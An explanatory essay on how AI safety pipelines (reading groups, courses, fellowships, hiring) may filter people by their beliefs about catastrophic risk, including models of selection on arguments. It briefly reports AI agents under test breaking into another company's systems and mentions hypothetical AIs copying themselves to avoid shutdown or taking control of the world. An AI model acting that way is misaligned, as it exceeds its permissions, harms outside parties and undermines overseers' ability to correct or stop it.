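# How recruitment and hiring in AI safety filter entrants by their beliefs about risk

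## How people enter AI safety work

AI safety is the field of research, policy and support work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its members study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, test them for dangerous abilities, draft rules for companies and governments, and run the organisations that do this work. Most newcomers enter through what people in the field call the pipeline: a student reading group or introductory course, then a research or policy fellowship, then a job. Some people drop out at each step, and those who stay may think differently about AI from those who leave.

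Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This broad definition would include work on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. But they also show that researchers and organisations tend to describe the goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophic risks from future systems. These are risks of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. The choice of definition affects who counts as an insider. Under the narrower one, a researcher who studies algorithmic bias and thinks extinction far-fetched is outside the field, even if no programme has ever rejected her.

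A person's risk estimate, informally called p(doom), is the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. Two people's estimates are comparable only if both have the same outcome and period in mind, which they often do not in casual conversation.

### Effective altruism and the early routes

Many of the first routes into AI safety ran through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and working time. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, traces the movement from malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation to its present concern with existential risks from AI, and finds that it now dominates the AI safety ecosystem. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close ties to the movement.) This dominance is partly because effective altruists took up the problem early,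 when most academics still considered it fringe, so a student worried about these risks had few university departments to turn to.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest philanthropic funder. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal writes that her team there gave more than $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of capable people working on global catastrophic risks, mostly those from AI. Its grantees include student groups, the largest introductory course and the best-known fellowship, so the same funder supports people at every stage before they get a job.

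The movement also ran recruiting programs. In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours (a careers adviser that grew out of effective altruism), and 12% named the movement's conferences. The team chose the respondents itself and wanted to evaluate its own grants, but the survey is decent evidence about the routes that successful entrants took. Because it covered only people who had entered the field or come close, it doesn't show how many others started on the same routes and gave up.

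The link between effective altruism and AI safety has since loosened. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. But the movement's ideas still underlie the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community's forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions, calls effective altruism and the study of existential risk foundational to AI safety.

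### From reading group to job

The first step is often a student group that meets to discuss set texts. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs one called the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, though "fellowship" means something quite different at later stages. It took applications for spring 2026, and its past participants have mostly been Harvard undergraduates and graduate students. There seems to be no published count of the students in such groups worldwide. The nearest figure is for the people who run them. Kairos (2026), which funds and advises student groups, reports that its Pathfinder programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100.

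Introductory courses serve roughly the same purpose for people without a group nearby. The largest provider, BlueDot Impact, began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants for its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people for 2023, 3,500 for 2024, and more than 10,000 in total by late 2026. That total includes courses in AI governance and biosecurity (preventing engineered and natural pandemics). The courses are free, meet online in small cohorts and take 25 to 40 hours, which fits around a degree or a job.

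A fellowship requires much more. Fellows work on a research or policy project under an experienced mentor, usually full time and for pay. The best-known programme is MATS, based in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, its largest until then. In the autumn, MATS moved to three cohorts a year. There are smaller programmes for policy, such as GovAI's three-month fellowship, which had a record 74 people according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Many people take SPAR, a remote research programme run by Kairos, before a full-time fellowship. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 participants in its latest round. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of what the field has published about its own hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish a fellowship in 2026 across all such programmes.

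The last step is a job at an AI company, government institute, university or nonprofit. Kairos, for example, is a small employer that had three staff in January 2026 and twelve later in the year, with ten roles open and a target of eighteen staff by December. There is only a rough figure for the whole field. Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot Impact, said on its podcast in October 2026 that "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on making AI go well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no reliable estimate for 2026, and the last one its author trusted dates from 2023.

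Growth in the number of people trying to enter the field is easier to document than the field's size. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold over three years. The number of places has also increased, but more slowly. MATS counted 446 past and present fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 cohort and 631 alumni when it advertised its winter 2027 cohort.

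### How many people remain

Nobody has followed one group of people from a first meeting to a job, so the best available substitute is a set of rates, each from a different programme.

| Step | Go on, per 1,000 | Source and what it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading group to any later step | unknown | no published figure |
| Introductory course to an "impactful role" within six months | 250 | BlueDot Impact, on its own graduates |
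| SPAR application to a place | more than 83 | Kairos, one round in 2026 |
| MATS fellowship to work in AI safety or security | 750 | MATS, on alumni who finished before 2026 |

The table lacks an official acceptance rate for MATS. A pseudonymous applicant, yeedrag (2025), estimates it at 5 to 8%, partly from hearsay, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. If that is right, 1,000 applications to MATS lead to 50 to 80 fellows and, at the alumni rate, about 40 to 60 people who later work in the field. But people apply to several programmes at once and try again when they fail, and MATS says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. A determined applicant therefore has a better chance of getting in somewhere than any single acceptance rate suggests.

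The other rates are less consistent with each other. If BlueDot's 25% held for all of its 10,000 participants, 2,500 of them would be in impactful roles, about as many people as Erwan counts in the entire field. Some will have gone into biosecurity, and some probably had relevant jobs already, but the most likely explanation is that "impactful role" covers much more than full-time AI safety work.

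A similar problem arises with fellowships. If 2,000 people finish one in 2026 and 80% of them stay in the field, as is often quoted, then 1,600 people will join a workforce of two or three thousand in one year. Growth that fast is possible, but it is more plausible that many fellows are counted more than once because they take two or three programmes in a row, and that others return to a degree or an old job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also questions whether the 80% figure applies far beyond MATS, especially to short or remote programmes.

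Kairos took a stricter approach. It searched for everyone who had been through its programmes, checked the results by hand, and found about 80 people in full-time roles. It counted only jobs at organisations it considered "mission-aligned", so someone who took a safety job at a firm with other priorities might not be counted.

Even the seemingly solid 75% figure for MATS shows only where alumni ended up, not where they would have gone without the programme. A survey of alumni covered this question, but *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the 123 replies, warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. All these figures count people, and none records what they believed about catastrophic risk when they first attended a reading group or started a job.

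### Self-selection, screening and persuasion

Self-selection is filtering by people's own choices to apply, continue or leave. For example, Hanna, a second-year computer science student who is already a little uneasy about AI risk, sees a poster for a reading group on the subject and decides to go. Her flatmate sees the same poster, thinks it is science fiction and stays at home. By the fourth week, several members have stopped coming because they found the readings thin. Nobody sent away the flatmate or the members who left.

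In the fifth week, Hanna reads an argument she cannot answer, and her risk estimate rises from 3% to 10%. This is persuasion, a change in a person's own belief during a step, rather than a change in who is present. Persuasion can also lower an estimate, as when another member finds a flaw in the same text and goes from 10% to 3%.

Hanna takes a course over the summer and then applies for a fellowship. The application is itself a test of motivation because it can take many hours. yeedrag logged 22 hours on an application to MATS and received no offer. A sceptic might still spend those hours for the research training or the stipend, but the time required probably puts off the mildly curious more than the worried. The programme selects applicants using written answers, tests and a review by mentors, and it rejects Hanna the first time and admits her the second. This selection by an organisation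 is called screening. Hanna is screened again when she applies for a job, and the employer chooses her over an equally skilled candidate because she seems to care more about the purpose of the work.

Screening can begin earlier than applicants notice. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* describes an introductory conversation in which the project's staff assess potential founders for "mission alignment", among other things. A first-year student who joins one of these groups without being screened may therefore study readings chosen by someone who was.

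A filter is any step after which the people who remain differ systematically from those who started. The two forms are self-selection and screening. A step can lose most of its people without being a filter. If a programme chose its fellows by lottery, the group would shrink but its mix of beliefs would stay the same, apart from chance. Real admissions are partly random too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and suggests that the field probably loses many promising people for fairly random reasons. A step can also filter people by their beliefs without being designed to. For example, a coding test changes a group's average risk estimate if good programmers happen to hold higher or lower estimates than bad ones.

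A reading group's average estimate of AI risk can rise because skeptical members leave or because members change their minds, and the final average doesn't show which happened. Suppose ten students join, five who put the risk at 2% and five who put it at 20%, for an average of 11%. If four of the low five leave and nobody changes their mind, the remaining six average 17%. If all ten stay and the readings move the low five from 2% to 14%, the average is also 17%. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to survey the same people before and after, including those who left.

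Real careers mix these processes. Bergal's article includes short accounts of how several people entered the field. An AI model summarised the accounts, and all of them are success stories. Max decided in high school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well. He needed no persuading about that, only contacts and a place to work. Catherine became interested after she made friends in an Oxford student group who cared about AI safety and "argued with them a bunch". She then did two fellowships before applying for a job with a funder. In her case, persuasion came first and led to self-selection, since someone who wasn't interested in the arguments would probably not have applied.

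People can also be persuaded before they enter the pipeline. Kairos reports that many recent applicants cite Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, or the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. These applicants arrive already worried, so to a reading group they look self-selected, although the news changed their minds.

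When most people who reach AI safety fellowships and employers take catastrophic risk seriously, the arguments may have persuaded them, doubters may have left early, or doubters may never have got in. All three processes may have contributed, and a head count cannot show how much each one did. If the arguments changed most people's minds, their agreement is at least some evidence about the arguments. It is much weaker evidence if the doubters left early or never got in.

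## Risk estimates, openness and willingness to act are different things to select on

The claim that AI safety programmes select people who take the risk seriously may mean that these people think a catastrophe is likely, that they consider the arguments fairly, or that they would change careers over even a small risk. These properties often go together, but a person can have one without the others, so programmes that select on different properties end up with different people.

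### Defining the properties

A risk estimate is a single number, and careful people are sometimes surprised by their own. Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. He divided the argument into six stages, and reviewers gave a probability for each. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked them only for "a loose sense" of where they stood on imprecise claims. One reviewer's answers multiplied out to 0.4%. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. A programme that admitted only people whose estimates were above 1% might have accepted or rejected him depending on how it asked the question.

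Openness to the arguments is how far a person's risk estimate would move, in either direction, in response to good evidence. This is easiest to measure in odds. An estimate of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, and 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199. If a new finding is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that isn't, the odds should double. The 60% then becomes 75%, and the 0.5% becomes about 1%. One person moved fifteen percentage points and the other moved half a point, but they responded equally well to the evidence.

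Suppose a piece of evidence should multiply a person's odds by L, and the person actually multiplies them by L^k. Then k measures openness. It is 1 for someone who moves as far as the evidence warrants and 0 for someone who never moves. Openness differs from receptiveness, a general tendency to find arguments of this kind convincing whether or not they are sound. A receptive person raises her estimate even on a worthless argument, for which L is 1 and the odds should not change. In practice, people disagree about L, especially when the evidence is a chain of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

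Psychologists have defined rigidity, the opposite of openness, in much the same way. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* (Bowes et al., 2025) treated it as less updating of beliefs in response to evidence, in two American studies of political ideology with 6,181 participants. Another method is to ask people in advance what their estimate would be if a given event happened. The documentation for *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's package of code and data from a study of AI forecasts, gives the example of someone whose estimate is 3% and would stay at 3% after the event, which therefore has a "value of information" of zero for that person. One such answer may only mean that the event is irrelevant, but a person who gave the same answer for every conceivable event would be closed-minded.

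Willingness to act is the lowest risk estimate at which a person would take up the work. Two people who both put the risk at 5% differ in willingness to act if one would have started at 1% and the other would wait for 20%.

### Four applicants

Ruth has read nearly everything on AI risk and can make the case for expecting a catastrophe better than most people who believe it. She puts the probability of one at 0.5%. She applies for a fellowship because the research problems interest her, and she would leave for equally interesting ones elsewhere.

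Callum puts the risk at 60% and has turned down a better-paid job to apply. He has never weighed an objection, and when an interviewer gives him a strong one, he changes the subject. If he thought the risk was only 2%, he would have taken the other job.

Bea estimates the risk from AI at 2%. She can say which results would raise or lower her estimate, and she works on the problem because the stakes are so large.

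Viktor wants the job and doesn't care about the question. His honest estimate of the risk would be near zero, but he has learned the expected answers, so he says 30% and repeats the standard arguments.

| The programme selects on | Ruth | Callum | Bea | Viktor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere estimate above 10% | rejects | admits | rejects | rejects |
| Openness to the arguments | admits | rejects | admits | rejects |
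| Willingness to act on a small risk | rejects | rejects | admits | rejects |
| Stated concern | rejects | admits | depends on the question | admits |

The table applies only if a programme can observe whatever it selects on, and realistically it can observe only stated concern. An employer who took a refused salary as proof of commitment would admit Callum, although he would have stayed away if he had shared Bea's risk estimate. Bea's result depends on the interviewer's wording, because she sounds like a sceptic when asked for a numerical risk estimate but like a believer when asked how much the problem matters.

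The philosopher David Thorstad is a real and more extreme version of Ruth. Many arguments for catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. In an earlier review of Carlsmith's report, his overall estimate of the risk came to 0.00002%. Two commenters on the reviews judged the reviewers by their numbers. One "guffawed" at Thorstad's figure and told reviewers to practise their calibration. The other replied that extreme estimates are not wrong in principle, but agreed that some of the numbers looked ridiculous.

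Some people who work in AI safety think an AI takeover is unlikely. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted in 2023 and early 2024, includes Nora Belrose, who put the probability of a takeover at around 1%. She worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. Alex Turner rejected the usual story in which an AI system seizes power because its goals differ from ours, though he thought a takeover was possible if a human ordered one. The interviewer warned that everyone approached for an interview already accepted, at least somewhat, that AI could be an existential risk.

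### Why someone at 2% might commit fully

People routinely act on risks smaller than 2% when enough is at stake, so Bea isn't necessarily inconsistent in working to prevent a catastrophe that she thinks has only a 2% chance of happening. An expected-value calculation, which weights each outcome by its probability, makes her reasoning explicit.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. If its probability is 2%, the expected loss is 160 million lives. Suppose also that Bea's career would remove one part in 200,000 of the risk, lowering it from 2% to 1.99999%. That would save 800 lives in expectation. If she would save 100 lives in her best alternative career, say in malaria control, she would do eight times as much good by working on AI.

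These numbers are invented, but varying them shows which ones matter. With the same assumptions, the break-even estimate is 0.25%, so even Ruth would have reason to do the work. At Thorstad's 0.00002%, the expected gain from a career falls below a hundredth of a life, and malaria control is clearly the better choice. If AI safety careers were ten times less effective than assumed, the break-even estimate would rise to 2.5% and Bea should leave. Two people with the same risk estimate can therefore make different decisions about working on AI safety, because only one of them thinks the work helps.

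The calculation counts only people alive today. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would add the value of all later generations, but economists and philosophers have argued for acting on a low estimate without counting them. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts with the value American policy analysts place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that the longtermist case goes too far for a democracy, because it would support reducing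 the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies similar reasoning to forecasts from a 2022 tournament and concludes that even quite low forecasts imply high spending, provided that cost-effective ways to reduce the risk exist. That condition matters as much for Bea as for a government. She also has to accept a bet that a government doesn't, because her own career has a one in ten million chance of making the difference. Many people distrust any calculation in which a large enough stake makes up for such low odds. Someone who declines the bet may still be open to the arguments, and may even think the risk is higher than Bea does.

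Survey answers suggest that people who doubt the size of the risk are often still concerned about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is much easier than changing jobs.

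### Researchers who may have no estimate

Field also cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of machine-learning researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. A far smaller share has gone into AI safety. Perhaps these researchers would act only on a much higher risk, or see no useful work to do. Another possible explanation is that their answers mean very little, because many machine-learning researchers hold no probability of catastrophe at all. On this view, they will give one when surveyed, but in their work they set aside hypotheses that lack strong empirical support, including human extinction, without judging how likely they are.

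Critics can call this closed-minded because a researcher who ignores a danger acts as if its probability were close to zero, whether or not she ever gives a figure. They can also object that her standard of evidence suits some decisions better than others. A journal editor is right to wait for strong evidence before publishing a claim, but a building inspector who finds a cracked beam acts before the roof falls. If the danger is extinction, conclusive evidence would come too late to be useful.

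Refusing to name a probability can be defended as an accurate report of how little anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that probability is a poor tool here because the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. He splits a judgement into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability is the certainty of catastrophe divided by the sum of the two certainties. An estimate of 25% could therefore come from someone who is 0.25 certain of catastrophe and 0.75 certain of safety, or from someone whose certainties are only 0.001 and 0.003, with ignorance making up the other 0.996. If a researcher thinks there is no real evidence either way, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

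A researcher can coherently decline to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but that doesn't excuse inaction. Lohn measures the plausibility of catastrophe by subtracting from 100% a person's certainty that it won't happen. By this measure, a researcher with zero certainty that it won't happen finds catastrophe completely plausible. Lohn notes that alarmingly high plausibility could motivate more aggressive policy.

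The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offers the best evidence on whether a demanding standard goes with a closed mind. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. In odds, the sceptics' estimate rose by about a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so neither group moved much. Many participants didn't attribute the changes to the arguments.

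The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would update on real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as evaluators finding by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned group would worry less if no such finding appeared by then. So both groups could name evidence that would change their estimates, but they gave different weight to reasoning with many steps. In the notation above, the sceptics thought L was close to 1 for most theoretical arguments, which is compatible with a k of 1.

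A promise to update is weaker evidence than an actual update, and even one of the best test questions would close only about 5% of the gap. The study also had few participants, and most of the sceptics were forecasters rather than machine-learning researchers. Still, it suggests a reasonable way to distinguish people who require strong evidence from people with closed minds. Those who require strong evidence can say in advance what would change their minds, and their answer includes something short of the catastrophe. A programme that tests openness by how people respond to essays would miss this difference and reject both groups.

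Recruiters could also mistake unfamiliarity with the arguments for resistance to them. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may cause the lack of concern, or people who find the subject far-fetched may not read about it. Either way, someone who has never heard an argument has not yet shown whether they are open to it.

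### What each hypothesis predicts

If programmes select on the risk estimate itself, they reject Ruth and Bea however well they argue. The estimates of those admitted should then cluster above some minimum, with almost nobody at 1%, and rejected applicants should have clearly lower estimates than successful ones.

Selecting fellows for openness would exclude dogmatists at both ends of the range of risk estimates. New fellows' estimates should then vary nearly as widely as those of all applicants, and a low estimate should not by itself hurt an applicant's chances. The range may still narrow later, as fellows hear the same arguments repeatedly and some of them leave.

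If programmes look for willingness to act on a small risk, we should expect them to reject people who would do the work only if catastrophe looked likely, whatever those people's own estimates. Estimates among those admitted would vary widely, and many would be in the low single digits. Fellows who put the risk at 2% would probably also be readier than those who put it at 60% to say that they would stay if the risk turned out to be smaller than they thought, because anyone who needed a high estimate to do the work would not have applied at 2%.

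If organizations selected applicants for stated concern, they would reject people who admitted their doubts and accept people who convincingly pretended to be concerned. The risk estimates in application forms would be high and close together, while the same people's estimates in an anonymous survey would vary more, with some near zero. The other hypotheses give no reason to expect this difference.

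Fellows could sincerely hold a wide range of risk estimates whether a programme selects on openness or on willingness to act, so a survey of their estimates alone could not distinguish the two criteria. Admission decisions about applicants like Ruth could distinguish them, because a programme would admit her if it selects on openness but reject her if it wants people who will act on a small risk.

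## Why a filter on openness can still select for agreement

A reading group that welcomes anyone willing to hear the case for catastrophic risk can end up with members who nearly all accept it. This can happen even if the organisers never favour believers, and even if the case is weak. Organisers mostly judge willingness to listen by who keeps coming, and people are more likely to come back if last week's argument convinced them.

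### Trammell's argument

The economist Philip Trammell described this process in a blog post called *But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?* The pseudonymous user Noosphere89 (2025) reposted its core under the same title on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. Trammell begins with someone who comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of the world's philanthropic money and talent, or that Sikhism is true. She hears a first round of arguments and judges how compelling they are. Her impression is the arguments' true strength plus a random error. The errors average zero across people, so some find the case stronger than it is and others find it weaker.

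If the first round of arguments doesn't impress her enough, she leaves. If it does, she decides the claim is worth more of her time, raises her remaining objections, and gets a second round from an advocate (or a search engine). This repeats after every round. The people who hear the fifth round all found the first four compelling, and any errors they made in judging those rounds probably favoured the claim.

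Trammell concludes that after a few rounds, most people who have studied the claim in depth may believe it, even if most of a random audience would reject it after hearing everything. This can happen without anyone lying or turning people away. Every listener may be perfectly open (k = 1 in the notation of the previous section) and still misjudge L, the strength of the evidence, and the people who remain are those who overestimate it.

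### A worked example

In a simple model, each person has a fixed probability p of accepting any round of argument, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. Half of a random audience accepts any given round. People leave at the first round they reject.

Someone who accepts each round with probability p accepts nine in a row with probability p^9. The average of p^9 over the whole population is 1/10, so a tenth of the people reach round ten. The average of p^10 is 1/11, so 1/11 of the population accepts all ten rounds. So of the people who reach round ten, the share who accept it is 1/11 divided by 1/10, or 10/11. In general, among people who have accepted k rounds, (k+1)/(k+2) accept the next one.

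| Round | People who hear it, out of 1,000 | Share of them who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 67% |
| 3 | 333 | 75% |
| 5 | 200 | 83% |
| 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 20 | 50 | 95% |

The tenth round is no better than the first, and nobody's p has changed. The rate rises because people with a low p have left. At the start, one person in ten has a p above 0.9, but by round ten about two in three do. The calculation is the same whether the claim is true or false.

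The size of the effect depends on how much people differ. In round two, the acceptance rate is the average p plus the variance of p divided by the average. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is 1/2 + 1/6, or 67%, but if p is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, it is only 50.7%. People presumably differ least over a proof or a clear experiment and most over informal reasoning. A commenter in *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* worries about effective altruism because so many of its arguments are qualitative. The commenter's examples include the classic case for instrumental convergence, claims about what future AI agents will be able to do, and arguments about the moral importance of the far future, though the commenter accepts the arguments about the far future.

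### Changing the assumptions

In the model, people who like the first round tend to like the rest. Suppose instead that errors are independent, so that everyone in effect tosses a fair coin at each round. Only two people in 1,000 would hear round ten, and one of them would reject it. Agreement would never rise above 50%, because the people who stayed would be no different from those who left.

But independent errors can still produce agreement if people remember their earlier impressions. In a simple model, each listener keeps a score that starts at zero. A coin toss decides whether a round strikes her as strong, which adds a point, or weak, which subtracts one, and she leaves when her score falls below zero. Half of the audience leaves after round one. About a quarter reach round eleven, and 11/12 of them stay after it, because most have enough points to survive a weak round. Charlie Steiner,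 replying to Noosphere89, proposed a similar model in which people get fed up with the whole case rather than with one argument, and he guessed that this would make little difference, which is true in this simple model.

Adding the best objections to the reading list helps filter out people who are swayed by any argument, but not people who lean towards the conclusion. Suppose a course pairs each argument with an objection, and people leave if they reject the argument or accept the objection. Someone with a high p, the probability of accepting an argument, may be drawn to the conclusion itself. She then dismisses objections as readily as she accepts arguments. Each objection makes the filter stronger, because she is more likely to pass it than someone with a lower p. If she is instead swayed by any argument, she passes each pair with probability p(1−p), which is at most a quarter.

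A one-sided reading list can also change people's views directly. AI Impacts ran what its staff called a "casual little survey" of the American public's reactions to arguments for AI risk, and adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect. One commenter suspected that people were reacting to the mere existence of a counterargument, and suggested following each one with a response, which might cancel that reaction or reverse the result again. If people respond to reading lists in the same way, whoever decides where a list stops has a lot of influence over what readers conclude.

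Even a fair-minded organiser may struggle to find the best objections, because people who reject the case for concern in the first week rarely spend years improving their reasons. Those who accept it may make a career of answering objections, so the published arguments for concern will tend to be more numerous and better developed than those against it. This imbalance doesn't prove that the process went wrong, since a position can also have more good arguments because it is correct, as with the view that the Earth is round.

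Keeping doubters in the group makes the largest difference. If all 1,000 people heard all ten rounds, 500 would accept round ten. If believing the conclusion requires accepting every round, 91 people would believe it, the same number as when people could leave. But they would be 9% of those who had heard the whole case, instead of 91%. Some doubters stay for other reasons. Ruth, the applicant who puts the risk at 0.5%, likes the research problems. The more members like her a group has, the less the filter distorts the group's average.

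This calculation assumes that people don't become more receptive as they listen. Levy (2026), in *When Should we Argue?*, says that political partisans do seem to respond to arguments, but often too little for anyone to notice. Small responses would add up in people who stayed. If each of ten rounds multiplied a doubter's odds by 1.3, her estimate would rise from 1% to 12%, though no single round would seem to have convinced her. But Dutilh Novaes (2023) cites evidence of polarisation, in which people often become surer of their view after hearing arguments against it. Keeping such doubters would produce even less agreement. Trammell's claim that most of a captive audience would remain unpersuaded is therefore a prediction about people that a model can't test. The nearest thing to a test is the eight-week exchange between sceptical and concerned forecasters, in which the sceptics' median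 estimate hardly moved.

Some people neither accept the case nor leave. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is by a data scientist who organises effective altruism events in Finland in her free time. She wrote it to find out what was stopping her from thinking clearly about the subject, and for readers curious how someone can engage with the arguments without reaching a coherent opinion. The model doesn't account for her, and a survey that records only who agrees may miss her too.

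### Why each dropout's reason looks wrong

The case for catastrophic risk is often a long chain of informal steps, each of which seems plausible by itself. Trammell thinks this makes the filter more misleading, because people drop out at different steps and most observers would accept any particular step.

Suppose there are ten steps and each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting each one. Of 1,000 people, 349 accept all ten and 651 leave: 100 at the first step, 90 at the second, 81 at the third and so on. Whichever step a sceptic rejected, a believer can truthfully say that nine out of ten people who considered it accepted it. The sceptics are a majority, but they share no single objection, and each of them seems to have made an elementary mistake.

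The believers may be right about each of these sceptics and still be wrong about the conclusion. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. Carlsmith's argument has six stages, and 90% for each would give 53%. The majority is right to accept each step as probable, but a sceptic only has to doubt one step to doubt the conclusion.

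Someone who leaves also misses any later reply to her objection. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews with 22 effective altruists who either thought that AI couldn't plausibly cause human extinction by itself or considered AI safety overrated within the movement. Some raised objections that the interviewer thought had already been convincingly refuted, but they had not come across the refutations and had stopped thinking about the subject. Trammell's argument predicts this pattern, although it would also appear if the objections were simply bad. The interviews can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody showed the interviewees the refutations and recorded whether they changed their minds.

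A person's judgement may also be better than the reasons she can give for it. Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) rejects the idea that people should accept any argument they can't refute. Its author thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics and leave them unable to explain why he is wrong, but they would be unwise to believe whatever the best debater told them. In a reading group, "I can't find the flaw, but I don't believe it" sounds like a refusal to think, and anyone pressed for a better answer may make up a weak objection.

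### The comparison with advance-fee scams

In an advance-fee scam, a stranger promises a fortune in return for a small upfront payment. The emails often mention Nigeria, though most people know to distrust such a story. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains why a scammer might prefer a story that hardly anyone believes. Emails cost almost nothing to send, but each reply takes a lot of the scammer's time, and most people who reply would never pay. If 1% of people are potential victims, pursuing everyone is profitable only when a success brings in more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. An absurd opening puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less effort on people who would later see through the scheme.

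Noosphere89 quotes another user, 1a3orn, who applies this to movements. If a movement's early arguments are worse, fewer people will be left to dispute the later ones. The worked model gives the same result. Suppose an implausible opening claim is as hard to accept as five ordinary rounds in a row. Only a sixth of the audience stays, but 6/7 of those people accept the next ordinary round, compared with 2/3 after an ordinary opening. 1a3orn adds that an abrasive leader may benefit in the same way, because fewer people will bother to read his work and refute it. Nobody has to intend this, since groups with this structure may last longer than others.

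AI safety differs from a scam in ways that weaken the comparison. A scammer only wants payment, so he loses nothing when sceptics delete his email, but a research programme needs people who notice mistakes and is worse off if it deters them. Since the Hugging Face incident, the opening claim has also seemed less far-fetched to many newcomers, so it filters out fewer of them.

### Critics who answered badly

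Some critics did hear the later rounds of argument. Raemon, another LessWrong user, replied to Noosphere89 that he at first held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because the arguments were complex and he could imagine clever people persuading him of something false. Over about four years he read the critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and became more confident in the case because they didn't seem to him to understand or address the main points. He has since found critics who engage with most of the real points, but they have changed his mind only about what might be best to do.

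Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is evidence for a claim but thought that selection limits how strong that evidence is. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the published criticism would be poor 90% of the time if the claim were true, and 70% of the time if the claim were false but most able critics had lost interest early. Reading poor criticism should then multiply the odds by 0.9/0.7, which raises an estimate of 10% to only 12.5%. If the able critics had all stayed, criticism of a false claim might be poor only 20% of the time, and reading poor criticism would raise the estimate from 10% to 33%. How much Raemon should have learned therefore depends on how many good critics never wrote anything.

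Poor criticism of a claim is also weak evidence about which version of it is right. Buck Shlegeris, in *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"*, recalls that in 2010–2014 he believed AI safety was a big deal and that the arguments against it were "all pretty stupid". He still thinks he was right about the arguments, but he had expected one AI system to improve itself and take control of the world, which he came to see as massively oversimplified. He had been better at finding flaws in other people's reasoning than in his own. He also noticed that people are often bad at explaining why they believe things, so by dismissing their poor arguments he may have dismissed something they had learned from experience.

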